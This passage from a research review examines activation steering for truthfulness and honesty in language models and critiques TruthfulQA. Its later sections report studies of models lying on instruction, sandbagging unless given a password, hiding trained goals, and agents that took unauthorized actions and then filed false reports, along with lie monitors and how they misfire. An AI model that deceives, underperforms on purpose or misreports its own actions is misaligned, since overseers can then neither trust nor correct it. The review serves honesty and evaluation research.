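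After each new token, the method averages the predictions of the probes on the 24 best attention heads into a probability p that the answer is going wrong. If p exceeds a threshold of 0.4 to 0.5, the method deletes the last 10 tokens and the model generates again from that point with steering of strength α·p. Otherwise, the model continues without steering. For example, with α at 60 and a threshold of 0.4, a p of 0.3 leads to no steering and a p of 0.5 leads to steering of strength 30.

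Deleting tokens matters because steering can't change words the model has already written. If the model has written that the capital of Australia is Sydney, steering the rest of the sentence won't remove the error. Using the question alone to decide whether to steer would avoid this problem, but the probes can't predict well at that stage which answers will be false. For most TruthfulQA questions, they gave a probability of truth between 0.3 and 0.5 before the model had written anything.

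The table shows how LLaMA-2-7B-Chat scored with the full method and with parts of it removed.

| Version | True × informative | MC1 |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 66.5% | 33.4% |
| ITI (constant push) | 76.1% | 38.3% |
| Full method | 80.6% | 48.7% |
| Same strength for every push | 82.1% | 43.0% |
| No backtracking | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Decision from the question alone | 72.6% | 41.9% |

Without backtracking, the combined score fell below that of the unsteered model. Setting the steering strength by p helped on multiple choice but slightly lowered the score for written answers, so the gain on written answers came from choosing when to steer and from rewriting the faulty tokens. The jump in MC1 is harder to interpret because, in multiple choice, the method runs the probes on each candidate answer. Part of the improvement may therefore come from the probes detecting false options and triggering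 steering against them.

ITI raised the share of true answers from 66.8% to 94.5% but cut the share of informative ones from 99.5% to 80.6%. The choice of direction again affected this trade-off. The full method in the table, which pushes along the probes' weights, gave 93.9% true answers and 85.8% informative ones. A version that used differences in means gave 88.4% true answers and 95.0% informative ones, and had the highest combined score, 83.9%.

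### Several directions, curved paths and feedback

Other methods replace the single direction. According to Cheng and colleagues, Truth Forest trains several perpendicular probes and combines their directions, while ACT sorts examples into clusters and computes a vector for each. ODESteer, which Hongjue Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2026, uses a learned function to guide the activation along a path described by a differential equation. The direction of the push can change as the activation moves, whereas ITI moves it in a straight line.

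Shifting the activations in one layer also changes what all later layers compute, and most methods don't account for this. If each layer is corrected without allowing for earlier corrections, the corrections may add up and overshoot. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, treat this as a problem in control theory, the mathematics behind thermostats and autopilots.

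Their method, A-LQR, computes the difference in means at each layer and splits it into a direction v of length 1 and a length μ. It sets a target of λμ for how far the activation z should lie along v, where λ is a strength that the user chooses. The shortfall at each layer is

e = λμ − v·z

If μ is 4 and λ is 1.5, the target is 6. An activation at 5 has a shortfall of 1 and an activation at 2 has a shortfall of 4, so the second receives a push four times as large. If an activation is beyond the target, the shortfall is negative and the method pushes it back.

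The simplest correction would add e·v, which moves the activation exactly to the target. A-LQR instead adds e·Kv, where the matrix K takes later layers into account. To find K, Skifstad and colleagues approximate each layer by a matrix that describes how a small change in its input changes its output. They then solve for the corrections that minimize a weighted sum, over all layers, of the squared distance from the target and the squared size of the correction. Solving this for every token would be slow, but they found that each layer's approximating matrix is fairly similar across prompts, so they compute K once in advance and measure only the shortfall e during generation.

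### Writing the shift into the weights

ITI can be stored in a model's bias terms, but it then adds the same vector for every input. In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) instead use a truth direction to change the weights, so the size of the shift depends on the input. They have the model answer TruthfulQA questions, use another language model to label the answers as truthful or not, and compute the difference in means v at each layer. Then they edit individual attention heads and neurons.

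A component multiplies its input h by a matrix W to produce its output Wh. The edit adds to this output a multiple of v proportional to v·Wh, which measures how strongly the component already writes in that direction. This increases or decreases the component's existing contribution along v.

The amount depends on g, the cosine similarity between v and the component's average output:

λ = sign(g) × max(|g| − ρa, 0) / (ρ(1 − a))

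Here λ is the strength of the edit, ρ limits the total amount of editing, and a controls how many components remain unchanged. With ρ at 0.4 and a at 0.5, a component with g = 0.5 gets λ = 1.5, one with g = −0.3 gets λ = −0.5, and one with g = 0.1 gets λ = 0. The edit therefore strengthens components that usually write toward truth, weakens those that write against it, and leaves unchanged those with little connection to it. For truthfulness, most of the edits were to a small number of attention heads. In Gemma-2-2B, the edits mainly weakened heads.

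Sun and colleagues measured how often a model gives a true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, this rate rose from 40.3% to 53.1%, while average accuracy on tests of common sense, programming and school mathematics fell from 65.8% to 62.7%. Mathematics accuracy fell most, from 74.7% to 68.5%. When a different language model labeled the answers, the rate rose only to 50.6%, but average accuracy on the other tests did not fall.

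Guessing between one true and one false answer would score about 50%, so an edit could improve on 40.3% just by weakening the model's preference for misconceptions. With an alternative version that edited every component, Llama answered no questions correctly on the other three tests but scored 57.95% on TruthfulQA, higher than with the successful edit. Steer2Edit preserved accuracy on the other tests, so its own gain doesn't come from this kind of collapse, but a truthfulness score of this type means little without a measure of how much the edit harms other abilities.

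### Gains and costs on newer models

Skifstad and colleagues tested several methods on the same models with the same judges. The first row of the table shows the unsteered model's combined score for true and informative answers and its MMLU score. The other rows show how much each method changed those scores, in percentage points. Activation addition simply adds a fixed steering vector, and S-PID is a simpler controller with the same target as A-LQR.

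| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3-8B | Qwen2.5-14B | Qwen2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 48.6 / 51.9 | 46.2 / 64.7 | 53.2 / 78.8 | 55.3 / 82.8 |
| ITI | −1.1 / +2.0 | +7.0 / +2.5 | +3.8 / +0.2 | −2.1 / +0.2 |
| Activation addition | +10.3 / −16.6 | +12.9 / −18.1 | +2.7 / −17.8 | – |
| ODESteer | +14.9 / +1.0 | +16.1 / −5.1 | +18.4 / −0.7 | – |
| S-PID | +9.6 / −1.2 | +16.8 / −0.3 | +8.3 / −2.9 | +23.2 / −3.6 |
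| A-LQR | +19.2 / −3.2 | +17.4 / +0.3 | +23.1 / −7.1 | +29.4 / −7.4 |

ITI did much worse here than in 2023, and it slightly lowered the combined score on two of the four models. Researchers may tune a rival's method less carefully than their own, but Cheng and colleagues also found little benefit from ITI. Their own method raised MC1 by 24.6 points in Qwen2.5-7B, 23.5 more than ITI, so ITI raised it by about one point.

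A-LQR raised truthfulness the most on every model, but it lowered scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, by about seven points on both Qwen models. On Qwen2.5-14B, ODESteer came within five points of A-LQR's truthfulness gain and lost less than one point on MMLU. Skifstad and colleagues tuned each method for truthfulness without looking at MMLU, so the MMLU results are a fair test of side effects, though many of the smaller changes are within the margin of error. On Llama-3-8B, S-PID did almost as well as A-LQR, so most of the benefit there seems to come from feedback and little from anticipating later layers.

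All four models date from 2024. Sun and colleagues also edited a 2025 model, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, but they did so to shorten its reasoning, not to make it more truthful.

### Steering against asking

The baseline in these comparisons is a model that was not specifically asked to be truthful, so changing the prompt alone might produce some of the improvement. Li and colleagues compared ITI with few-shot prompting, in which the prompt contains example questions with good answers. Both methods used 5% of the TruthfulQA questions.

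| LLaMA-7B | True × informative | True |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30.5% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuning on the same questions | 36.1% | 47.1% |
| ITI | 43.5% | 49.1% |
| Few-shot prompting | 49.5% | 49.5% |
| Few-shot prompting and ITI | 51.4% | 53.5% |

Prompting and ITI produced almost the same share of true answers, but the prompted answers were nearly all informative. Adding ITI to prompting raised the share of true answers by another four points and the combined score by two. Showing this model examples therefore achieved most of what ITI did, though examples from the same benchmark give a model more information about the expected replies than a plain instruction would.

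In *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models*, Guardieiro, Khare and colleagues (2025) compared an instruction alone with five ways of steering activations, including difference in means. They used Llama-3-8B-Instruct on 15 tasks, including truthfulness. They also tested their own method, InstaBoost, which increases the model's attention to the instruction. It adds a constant B to the attention scores of the instruction's tokens in every head, which multiplies their weight by e^B before the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. If the instruction normally receives 10% of a head's attention, a fivefold boost raises this to 0.5/(0.5 + 0.9), or 36%.

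Across the tasks, the boosted instruction matched or beat both the plain instruction and the best steering method for each task, and it avoided the loss of fluency that steering caused. This is evidence that a boosted instruction can compete with steering, but weaker evidence that an ordinary one can, because without the boost's extra influence, steering may still outperform it on some tasks. Prompting's large lead over steering in AxBench may not carry over to truthfulness, because a model instructed to avoid misconceptions may not identify them.

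## What do honesty vectors from contrasting prompts control?

To make an honesty vector, researchers tell a model to be honest and then to be dishonest, and use the difference between the two sets of activations as a steering vector. Unlike inference-time intervention, this method doesn't need answers labeled true or false. Honesty vectors can make a model lie less, but there is little evidence that they correct its mistakes.

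### From two instructions to one vector

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) ran chat models on the same true statements twice. In one run they instructed the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and in the other a dishonest one. Each statement appeared as the model's own reply. They recorded the activations at every token of the reply and took the difference between the two runs.

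Zou and colleagues combined the differences into one direction using principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which a set of vectors varies most. PCA normally subtracts the average first, which here would remove the direction they wanted. Suppose two pairs of runs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). Subtracting their average, (3, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), so PCA finds the second coordinate, which has no consistent link to the instruction. To avoid this, they reversed the sign of every other difference. The vectors in the example become (3, 1) and (−3, 1), with an average of (0, 1). Subtracting it leaves (3, 0) and (−3, 0), so PCA finds the first coordinate.

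They call the result a reading vector, and its dot product with an activation can be used to identify which instruction the model received, with more than 90% accuracy on new examples. They also built a lie monitor by adding up these dot products over 20 middle layers at each token. In one test, a model played a student who had received a D− and thrown away the teacher's gradebook. The monitor responded more strongly when the student needed to avoid a bad grade and the model claimed a B+. But it also responded when the model mentioned the temptation to lie and then told the truth, so it detects mentions of lying as well as lies.

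When a model had been told to lie, adding the reading vector to its activations made it correctly name Mount Everest as the highest mountain. Subtracting the vector made an honest model place the highest mountain in the United States. These are individual demonstrations, so they don't show how often the intervention works.

### Three ways to use the contrast

The reading vector is the same for every input. Zou and colleagues also tried a contrast vector, which they computed separately for each input by running the model on it under both instructions and taking the difference. Because a change in one layer alters the next, they worked through the layers in order and recomputed the contrast at each one. This takes more than three times as much computation as an ordinary run.

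The third version trains the contrast into the model. Low-rank representation adaptation (LoRRA) leaves the original weights alone and adds a small set of new ones. For a weight matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, for example, the rank they used requires 65,536 new numbers instead of 16.8 million. If h is the original activation, c the contrast vector and h′ the activation with the new weights, training minimizes

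‖h′ − (h + αc)‖

The researchers set α to 5. After training, the model behaves as if the contrast had been added, without needing either instruction.

They tested all three on TruthfulQA with LLaMA-2-Chat, using a different pair of instructions, one asking for a truthful answer and the other for an untruthful one. The table shows MC1 scores in percent. For the last row, the researchers chose the answer that scored highest on a truthfulness direction. The range in that row covers three sets of training examples.

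| Method | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |
| Truthfulness read from activations | 55.0–58.9 | 49.6–54.2 |

The gains brought the 13B model close to GPT-4's performance on the same benchmark. Accuracy on ordinary question-answering benchmarks also rose during LoRRA training, so the gains did not come from a general loss of ability. Asking the model to be more truthful had not raised its score.

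Zou and colleagues attribute the gap between the first and last rows to dishonesty, meaning that the model gives answers it internally represents as false. The gap doesn't establish this, because MC1 ranks answers by the probability of their text, and a popular misconception can be probable text regardless of whether the model would label it true or false when asked.

### Pairs of answers

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, changed the answer instead of the instruction. They appended either "A" or "B" to two-option multiple-choice questions, so the prompts in each pair differed by one token. They averaged the differences between the activations at that token to get a steering vector, which they added at every token after the user's prompt.

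They derived one of their seven vectors, for hallucination, from questions that GPT-4 had written. Without steering, Llama 2 13B Chat gave the hallucinated option an average probability of 54%. Adding the vector raised this to 78%, and subtracting it lowered it to 42%. A system prompt against hallucination alone lowered the probability to 47%, and combining the prompt with subtraction gave 42%, the same as subtraction alone.

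Subtracting the vector lowered the average probability of the correct answer from 63% to 57% on a two-option version of MMLU, where guessing gives 50%. Panickssery and colleagues describe the effects on MMLU as insignificant, but this drop is almost half of the model's advantage over guessing. Subtracting five of the other six vectors also lowered the score, by 2 to 5 points, so much of the drop may come from shifting the model's activations at all, whichever vector is used. If subtracting the vector made the model more accurate, the score should have risen.

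### What each kind of pair leaves in the vector

A simple additive model shows what these vectors can contain. Suppose a true reply adds t to the activation and a false one subtracts t. An instruction to be honest adds i, and an instruction to be dishonest subtracts i. A reply that fits the instruction adds m, and one that doesn't subtracts m.

A true statement gives t + i + m under the honest instruction and t − i − m under the dishonest one. The difference is 2i + 2m, so t, the truth of the content, cancels. Contrasting answers under an ordinary, honest instruction instead cancels i and keeps t.

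| What differs within each pair | Difference |
|---|---|
| Instruction only, with true statements | 2i + 2m |
| Answer only | 2t + 2m |
| Instruction and reply together | 2t + 2i |

If Zou and colleagues had used equal numbers of true and false statements, m would have cancelled too, leaving only the effect of the instruction. This holds only if the effects add up, which they may not do in real activations. Even if they do, i covers everything that an instruction changes, including the character the model plays. The pairs therefore can't separate honesty from obedience to an instruction or from a persona, which only tests of behaviour can do.

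### Lies and mistakes

If an honesty vector represents truth, it should also help a model that is trying to answer correctly. Huan and colleagues provide some evidence against this in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They computed a vector at each layer from 200 pairs of prompts, each pair with one prompt asking for a lie and one for the truth, and applied it in layers 10 to 15. When told to lie, the model answered honestly 20% of the time. Pushing toward honesty raised this to 60%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0%.

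On MMLU, where nobody asked the model to lie, the same steering toward honesty lowered accuracy slightly, from 61.3% to 59.7%. The steering greatly reduced lying but did not make the model more accurate. A truth direction might have helped the model choose the correct option.

Huan and colleagues also compared the activations behind correct answers, honest mistakes and lies. The mistakes were closer to the correct answers than the lies were. This fits their earlier result that zeroing a few attention heads reduced lying only to the rate of ordinary errors. However, only the prompts for lies contained an instruction to say something false, so some of the separation may reflect that instruction rather than a difference between lying and being wrong.

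The vector also has an effect when the model isn't explicitly told to lie. In another experiment, the model played a salesperson with an incentive to hide a product's flaws. Steering made it more honest and usually lowered its sales, but prompting it to the same level of honesty lowered them more.

### Honesty when nobody asks for a lie

Other studies have tested honesty vectors on lies that weren't prompted by instructions like those used to compute the vectors. Many use *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), which measures honesty separately from accuracy by finding out what a model believes, giving it a reason to say something else, and comparing the answers. On this benchmark, larger models were more accurate but no more honest.

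Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) steered Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct and Qwen3.6-27B in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*. They derived the honesty vector from two system prompts that differed only in a closing instruction to report truthfully or to deflect. In the training scenarios, the model had made a mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user asked about it. The prompt always contained the relevant facts, so the vector concerns whether the model discloses facts it already has. Steering along this vector significantly raised honesty scores on MASK.

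The same direction also reduced deception in Among Us, a game in which some players have to deceive the others. It doubled the rate at which investigators discovered behaviours that models had been trained to hide, and it restored honesty in a model that had become broadly misaligned after narrow fine-tuning. These results suggest that the vector controls a more general disposition to disclose or conceal, because they are hard to explain if it only cancels one instruction.

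Herbster and colleagues compared a constant push with two methods that act only on tokens on the dishonest side of a threshold m. If v is the honesty direction with length 1, one method reflects the activation across the threshold:

h′ = h + 2α(m − v·h)v if v·h < m, and h′ = h otherwise

With m at 2 and α at 1, an activation at −1 along v moves to 5, one at 1.5 moves to 2.5, and one at 3 does not move. On MMLU and two tests of conversation, the constant push harmed general capabilities most and the reflection method harmed them least. The constant push also caused a lot of repetition in longer exchanges.

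Spreading the steering across layers can also help. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) distributed a fixed total steering strength over the layers in a bell curve. In six of seven models from the LLaMA, Qwen and Mistral families, this gave more honest answers on MASK than no steering or steering at a single layer.

An honesty vector can also differ from the direction that best detects lies. *The Agent Knew* (2026) studied AI agents that took unauthorized actions and then filed false reports about them. Pushing along an honesty vector lowered the share of false reports to 45%, compared with 67% for a random direction, and raised the share of honest disclosures to 24%, compared with 11%. The direction that predicted lies was almost exactly perpendicular to the honesty vector, and pushing along this lie-predicting direction didn't reduce lying at any strength.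 The honesty vector also left fewer reports intact than the random direction did, 80% compared with 96%.

### Hallucination as a character trait

Representation engineering used prompts that asked the model to pretend to be a certain kind of person, so its vector may represent a character. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues made this idea explicit in 2025 with persona vectors, which cover traits such as sycophancy and hallucination. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the method needs only a written description of the trait. It uses the description to generate contrasting responses, takes the difference between their mean activations, and keeps the vector from the layer where steering has the strongest effect. The projection of the last prompt token's activation onto this vector also predicts how strongly the reply will show the trait.

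The hallucination vector in *Steering at the Source* (2026) comes from contrasting two sets of system prompts, one beginning "You are a Hallucination assistant" and the other introducing a helpful assistant. The first set tells the model to play a character that makes things up, which is different from representing something false as true. Subtracting the vector should make the model less likely to invent an answer, but there is no obvious reason why it should make the model give the right one. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) somewhat supports the idea that such vectors control a persona, since vectors for ready-made roles reduced sycophancy about as well as vectors made specifically to target it.

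Chen and Arditi recommended preventative steering because it preserved MMLU accuracy. In this method, researchers add the vector for an unwanted trait during fine-tuning, so that training is less likely to build the trait into the weights, and remove the vector afterwards. Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, tested sycophancy and hallucination vectors on three models and found that the method still changed which requests the models refused. The size of the change depended on the trait. Goyal and Daumé's warning about relying on general benchmarks applies here too.

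Having a model play an honest person who believes that the Earth is flat could help separate the three readings. If the vector represents truth, steering with it should change the model's answer to "round". If it represents honesty, the answer should stay "flat", because the character believes it. If it represents the usual assistant persona, the model should drop the role.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

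The broadest comparison of honesty techniques comes from researchers at Anthropic. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, used five settings in which Claude models give answers they appear to know are false. Four are based on Claude Sonnet 3.7:

- MASK gives the model a role with a reason to lie.
- In the harm setting, the model answers multiple-choice questions wrongly when the user seems to want the answer for a harmful purpose.
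- A model trained to solve mathematics problems well only when the prompt contains a password is asked to solve them without it.
- Another model follows encrypted instructions and denies knowing about them.

The fifth setting uses a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 trained to pursue a hidden goal and conceal it.

Without intervention, the models answered honestly 27% of the time on average. Fine-tuning on unrelated examples of honest replies raised this to 52%, and adding a prompt that encouraged honesty raised it to 65%. Honesty steering helped, but less than simple prompting or fine-tuning. Preventative steering did not beat prompting either.

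To detect lies, the researchers asked each model whether its own earlier answers were false. The average AUROC was .82, but it fell to .54 when they steered the models toward honesty. They derived the honesty vector from a single pair of replies, one confessing to harmful goals and the other denying them. Steering with this vector may therefore have made the models more willing to confess, which could lead them to flag true answers as well as false ones.

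Using one pair of prompts was a weak version of the method, because the fine-tuning data came from about 10,000 system prompts and Herbster and colleagues used 50 scenarios. Wang and colleagues warn that techniques that did poorly might work better with more development. Their comparison measured honesty and lie detection, so it doesn't show whether each technique reduces general capability, or by how much.

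As a control, adding random noise to the activations did not generally make the models more honest, but it worked extremely well on the model with the password. Recovering the right answer from that model doesn't require an honesty direction, because almost any disturbance may disrupt its trained behavior of answering badly.

Results from models trained to lie can also be hard to interpret. Cooney, Africa and Irving, in *Did you lie?*, found that such models often don't verifiably believe the opposite of what they say. If a model believes its false answer, an honesty vector should leave the answer unchanged, so the lack of change wouldn't show whether the vector works. Marks and Nanda (2026) helped develop a more natural test using Qwen3 models, whose developers trained them to censor politically sensitive topics. These models often make false statements about subjects such as the Tiananmen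 protests but occasionally answer correctly, which suggests that they know the facts and suppress them.

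## Do higher truthfulness scores mean better tracking of truth?

Many studies of truthfulness steering measure success on TruthfulQA. A model that tracks truth better should give more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But a model's TruthfulQA score can also rise for other reasons, most simply because it declines more questions.

### How TruthfulQA works

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed *TruthfulQA* to measure imitative falsehoods, which are false answers that a model gives because they are common in its training text. Larger models imitate that text better, so they may repeat more of its errors. For example, the largest GPT-3 model's answer to what happens if you smash a mirror was that you will have seven years of bad luck, while the smallest model's answer was only that you smash a mirror.

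Lin and colleagues wrote the questions themselves. They tested a first batch on GPT-3, dropped the questions it consistently answered correctly, and kept 437. They then wrote 380 more without testing them. So over half the questions are ones that GPT-3, a 2020 model, tended to get wrong. Each question has several true and false reference answers and a source. An outside reader picked the true answer in 100 pairs and disagreed with the benchmark on 7. Another person, who could search the internet, gave true answers to 94% of 250 questions.

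An answer counts as true if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" counts as true. In the original study, people labelled the answers, and Lin and colleagues then trained the two GPT-3 judges to predict those labels. The truth judge matched the human labels on about 90% to 96% of answers from models it had not seen in training. It was less accurate on long answers and often marked carefully qualified ones as false. In a blind check of LLaMA-7B answers with and without inference-time intervention (ITI), Li and colleagues found that the judges slightly overrated truth and underrated informativeness, but didn't seem to favour answers produced with ITI.

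### Declining more questions

Suppose a model answers 40 of 100 questions correctly, and all its answers are informative. Its combined score for true and informative answers is .40 × 1.00 = .40. Steering then turns 30 of the wrong answers into "no comment". This raises the score to .70 × .70 = .49, because 70 answers now count as true and 70 as informative, although the model still gives only 40 right answers.

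If steering turned all 60 wrong answers into "no comment", the score would fall back to 1.00 × .40 = .40. Hedging alone can thus make the combined score rise and then fall as steering gets stronger, the pattern Li and colleagues found in LLaMA-7B.

A better measure is the share of answers that are both true and informative, which stays at .40 throughout this example. If T is the share of true answers and I the share of informative ones, and every uninformative answer counts as true, this share is

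T + I − 1

The table applies the formula to the scores that Li and colleagues report for ITI. The first row shows the results when Lin and colleagues gave GPT-3 a prompt that encouraged truthful answers. They measured the share in the last column directly, and the formula gives almost the same values. All figures are percentages.

| Change | True | Informative | Product | Both true and informative |
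|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, truthful prompt | 20.4 → 58.1 | 97.6 → 63.3 | 19.9 → 36.8 | 18.2 → 21.4 |
| LLaMA-7B, ITI | 31.6 → 49.1 | 96.5 → 88.6 | 30.5 → 43.5 | 28.1 → 37.7 |
| Alpaca, ITI | 32.7 → 66.6 | 99.4 → 97.7 | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.1 → 64.3 |
| Vicuna, ITI | 55.6 → 88.6 | 92.6 → 83.5 | 51.5 → 74.0 | 48.2 → 72.1 |

With the truthful prompt, GPT-3 gave nearly three times as many true answers, but almost all of the gain came from hedging. In LLaMA-7B, hedging could explain almost half of the rise in true answers. It explained very little of the gain in Alpaca, where the share of answers that were both true and informative still doubled.

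### Cues in the answer options

In the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA, the options can give away the answer. *Gaming TruthfulQA* (Alex Turner, writing as TurnTrout, 2025) analyzed 256 questions to find out how well simple rules would do without seeing the question. One rule eliminates any option that implies another, because only one can be correct. For example, two of the options for what "Puff the Magic Dragon" is about are smoking weed and smoking marijuana, which imply each other, so neither can be right. Another rule picks the odd one out, because the false options are often variations on the same misconception.

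| Rule | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Guess | 22.4% |
| Eliminate options that imply others, then guess | 57.1% |
| Pick the odd one out | 73% |
| Use whichever rule leaves fewer options, then guess | 79.6% |

The last figure is theoretical, and Turner notes that it may be slightly too high. Applying the rules with Gemini 1.5 Pro gave an accuracy of 66.6%, still above the 60% that GPT-4 scored at its release with the questions visible.

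A model can use these rules only if it sees all the options together. In the original MC1 scoring, which Li and colleagues used, the model assigns a probability to each answer separately. The flaw therefore doesn't directly undermine their MC1 results, but it does affect tests that list the options in the prompt.

In January 2025, the TruthfulQA team responded with a binary version, announced in *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*. It pairs one true answer with a false one that expresses the misconception, and keeps the two similar in length and format where possible. Models performed similarly on both versions, and nearly all did better on the binary one. The team concludes that models had probably not exploited the extra options much and that past results are likely valid. But guessing scores 50% on the binary version, so a model could do better there even if it had gained on the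 old version by picking the odd one out.

The binary version also has cues. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a small language model on half of the answer pairs without the questions, and it picked the true answer in 83% of the remaining pairs. Some of this accuracy may reflect knowledge, since one can judge the claim that "cough CPR" is ineffective for heart attacks without seeing the question. Chandak and colleagues also point out that a model doesn't necessarily use such shortcuts when it can see the question.

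In *Judging by the Cover*, Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026) used a classifier that can't draw on knowledge because it receives only six features of each answer: whether it opens with a negation, how many negations it contains, how much it hedges, how many words it has, how long its tokens are, and how varied its vocabulary is. The classifier told true answers from false ones with 68.9% accuracy. Without the negation count, its accuracy fell to 62.5%. According to the project's web page, 25% of true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of false ones. This is to be expected with questions about misconceptions, where the right answer is often "no".

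A steering direction computed as the difference in means between true and false TruthfulQA answers includes every average difference between them, so it probably pushes the model toward negation and hedging. This could raise the score on other TruthfulQA questions even if the model uses no information about the facts.

Namjoo and colleagues also removed the pairs that contributed most to these cues, leaving 476 of 790. The six-feature classifier was only 52.2% accurate on the remaining pairs. The ranking of 14 models on this cleaned set correlated at .915 with their ranking on the full set, slightly below the average of .96 for random subsets of the same size. The cues therefore don't seem to explain most of the differences between ordinary models. But the researchers didn't test steered models, which may depend on the cues more.

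Switching to another benchmark may not solve the problem. In HaluEval QA, a benchmark for detecting hallucinations, false answers average 11.2 words and true ones 2.3, so the six features separate them almost perfectly. Turner also found that the shorter answer was correct 65% of the time in the questions Panickssery and colleagues had used to compute their hallucination vector.

### Training and testing on the same kind of question

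Li and colleagues never tested a direction on the questions they had used to compute it, but all the questions came from the same small team and were of the same kind. Lin and colleagues intended TruthfulQA only for models that have seen no examples from it, because they suspected that seeing examples would make a model look more truthful than it is on real tasks.

The few-shot prompting results are consistent with this suspicion. Putting examples from the benchmark in the prompt raised LLaMA-7B's share of true answers about as much as ITI did. The examples could hardly have taught the model the facts needed for the other questions. They may have prompted it to use knowledge it already had, or just shown that the expected answer usually contradicts a popular belief.

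Namjoo and colleagues tested more directly what a classifier learns from TruthfulQA. They trained linear classifiers on representations from nine models, much like truth probes, and tested them on two new sets of 131 questions, each with a true and a false answer. In the first set, they reversed the cues, so the false answers contained the negations and hedges and the true ones were short, plain assertions. In the second, the answers were written without regard to the cues. The table shows how often four of the classifiers picked the true answer after training on the full or the cleaned TruthfulQA. Guessing would give 50%.

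| Model | Reversed cues, full | Reversed cues, cleaned | Natural answers, full | Natural answers, cleaned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 26.7% | 45.0% | 63.4% | 61.1% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 42.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% | 61.8% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 43.5% | 58.0% | 61.1% | 67.2% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 58.8% | 57.3% | 61.1% | 58.8% |

With reversed cues, the Llama classifier trained on the full benchmark picked the false answer almost three times out of four. Training on a random subset the same size as the cleaned one gave a similar accuracy, 24.2%, so the improvement after cleaning didn't come from having fewer examples. Cleaning significantly helped five of the nine classifiers. Even on the natural answers, the nine classifiers trained on the full benchmark were 53% to 68% accurate.

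These results show that a direction can separate true from false TruthfulQA answers well and still be a poor guide to truth elsewhere. Namjoo and colleagues only tested reading, and the best direction for reading truth is often not the best for changing answers, so the results are only indirect evidence about steering.

### When probabilities and written answers disagree

A multiple-choice score can rise while the model's written answers stay the same. Suppose a model gives a probability of 1% to the true option, 2% to the false option, and 60% to an answer that isn't among the options. If steering raises the true option to 3%, the model gets the multiple-choice question right but still writes the answer it gave 60%.

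The reverse happened when Li and colleagues used 5% of the questions to steer LLaMA-7B. The model wrote far more true answers, but its MC1 score rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. Hedging explains part of this, as the earlier calculation suggests. In other answers, the model may have avoided the misconception in words that don't match any of the options.

In *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Behavior Steering Interventions in LLMs*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2024) argue that researchers should test steering in open-ended generation, account for the model's confidence, use a measure that is comparable across behaviours, and compare results with the unsteered model. In one example, they used contrastive activation addition to make Llama 2 7B Chat more willing to accept changes to its programming. When they asked whether it would authorize a more formal tone and listed two options, the steered model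 chose to authorize it. When they asked the same question without the options, it replied that it couldn't change its tone without proper authorization.

The text alone can also be misleading. When the researchers steered the model to prefer short-term rewards, it still wrote that it would rather wait a year for a better car. But at the word that decided the answer, "latter" and "immediate" each had a probability of 39%, so another sample could have given the opposite answer. These are individual examples, so they don't show how often each kind of disagreement occurs.

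In a broader test, Pres and colleagues had GPT-4 write a truthful and a hallucinated continuation for each of 50 open-ended prompts. They then measured how steering changed the likelihood of these continuations, on a scale adjusted for each model, and focused on the most difficult cases, which were the least likely truthful continuations and the most likely hallucinated ones. In the most difficult quarter of each group, ITI raised the likelihood of truthful continuations by 0.08 and lowered that of hallucinated ones by the same amount. Subtracting a hallucination vector mainly made hallucinated continuations less likely. In the most difficult half of each group, it lowered their likelihood by 0.07 but raised that of truthful ones by only 0.02.

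This is evidence that ITI does more than make a model hedge, since it also made specific true continuations more likely. But the unsteered model already preferred most of the truthful continuations, and the test didn't measure any text the steered model wrote. Pres and colleagues acknowledge that GPT-4's text may differ from what Llama would produce, so their test doesn't fully meet their own first requirement.

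In an unreviewed forum post from 2026, an independent researcher reported adding a vector computed from TruthfulQA to Llama 3.1 8B while it wrote answers to factual questions. The vector changed the phrasing, for example making the model open with "While Thomas Edison" instead of a blunt statement, but it didn't change the facts in the answers. The result is weak evidence that TruthfulQA directions partly control style. The forum's automatic filter rejected the post, and a vector from ordinary factual questions didn't correct any answers either, so both vectors may have failed to change facts because of how the researcher applied them.

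### Mistakes on questions the model can answer

Some gains on TruthfulQA may still be real, because models sometimes give a wrong answer when they could produce the right one. Li and colleagues designed ITI for such errors, noting that a model can answer the same question wrongly in one context and correctly in another.

Lin and colleagues provide evidence that lack of knowledge isn't the main cause of false answers on TruthfulQA. They changed one to three words in each question to make it a question about ordinary trivia or common sense. Larger models did better on these control questions but generally worse on the originals. If a model repeats a superstition that it could also label as a superstition, steering can improve its answer without adding knowledge.

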